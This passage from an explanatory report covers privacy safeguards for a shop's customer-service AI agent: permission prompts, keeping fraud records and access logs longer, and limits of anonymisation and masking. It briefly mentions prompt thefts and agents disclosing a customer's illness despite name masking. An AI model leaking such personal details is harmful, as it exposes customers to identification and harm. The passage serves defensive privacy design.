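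Protective defaults also make agents ask for permission more often. In one of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, a travel agent would have taken four of six actions without asking under the platform's defaults. Under the user's preferences, it had to ask before every action the user had not already allowed, and refuse if the user was away. Kochar and colleagues worry about repeating the experience of cookie banners. If one in ten of the shop's 500 daily cases needed an employee to release another field, staff would face 50 requests a day.

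Deleting records can hide fraud. If a shop erases claims after 30 days, a customer who reports a missing parcel every two months looks honest each time. The shop could keep the address, date and refund from each claim for longer, in a separate database that the agent cannot read, and still delete the conversations. It should also keep access logs longer than transcripts, because some of the prompt thefts that Dragos uncovered had gone on for months. A shop with only 30 days of logs could not tell whose data it had sent to those providers.

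Text can still identify a person after names are removed. *RAT-Bench* (2026) tested anonymisation tools by having a language model infer personal attributes from the cleaned text, then estimating how easily someone could identify the person within the US population. Even the best tools were far from perfect, particularly when a combination of indirect details pointed to one person. The low recovery rates in the least-disclosure study are consistent with this, because those attackers tried to guess the hidden words from one message rather than identify the person behind it.

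An agent can also reveal a secret without using a name. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) found that masking cut the exposure of exact identifiers by a factor of four to six. Masking was much less effective at stopping agents from disclosing what a person had done, and with one of the two models tested, the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. If Ana's complaint says that she missed a chemotherapy appointment while waiting for her parcel, replacing her name leaves her illness in the text. If the message also includes her building's address, a neighbour who reads it may be able to identify her without the name.
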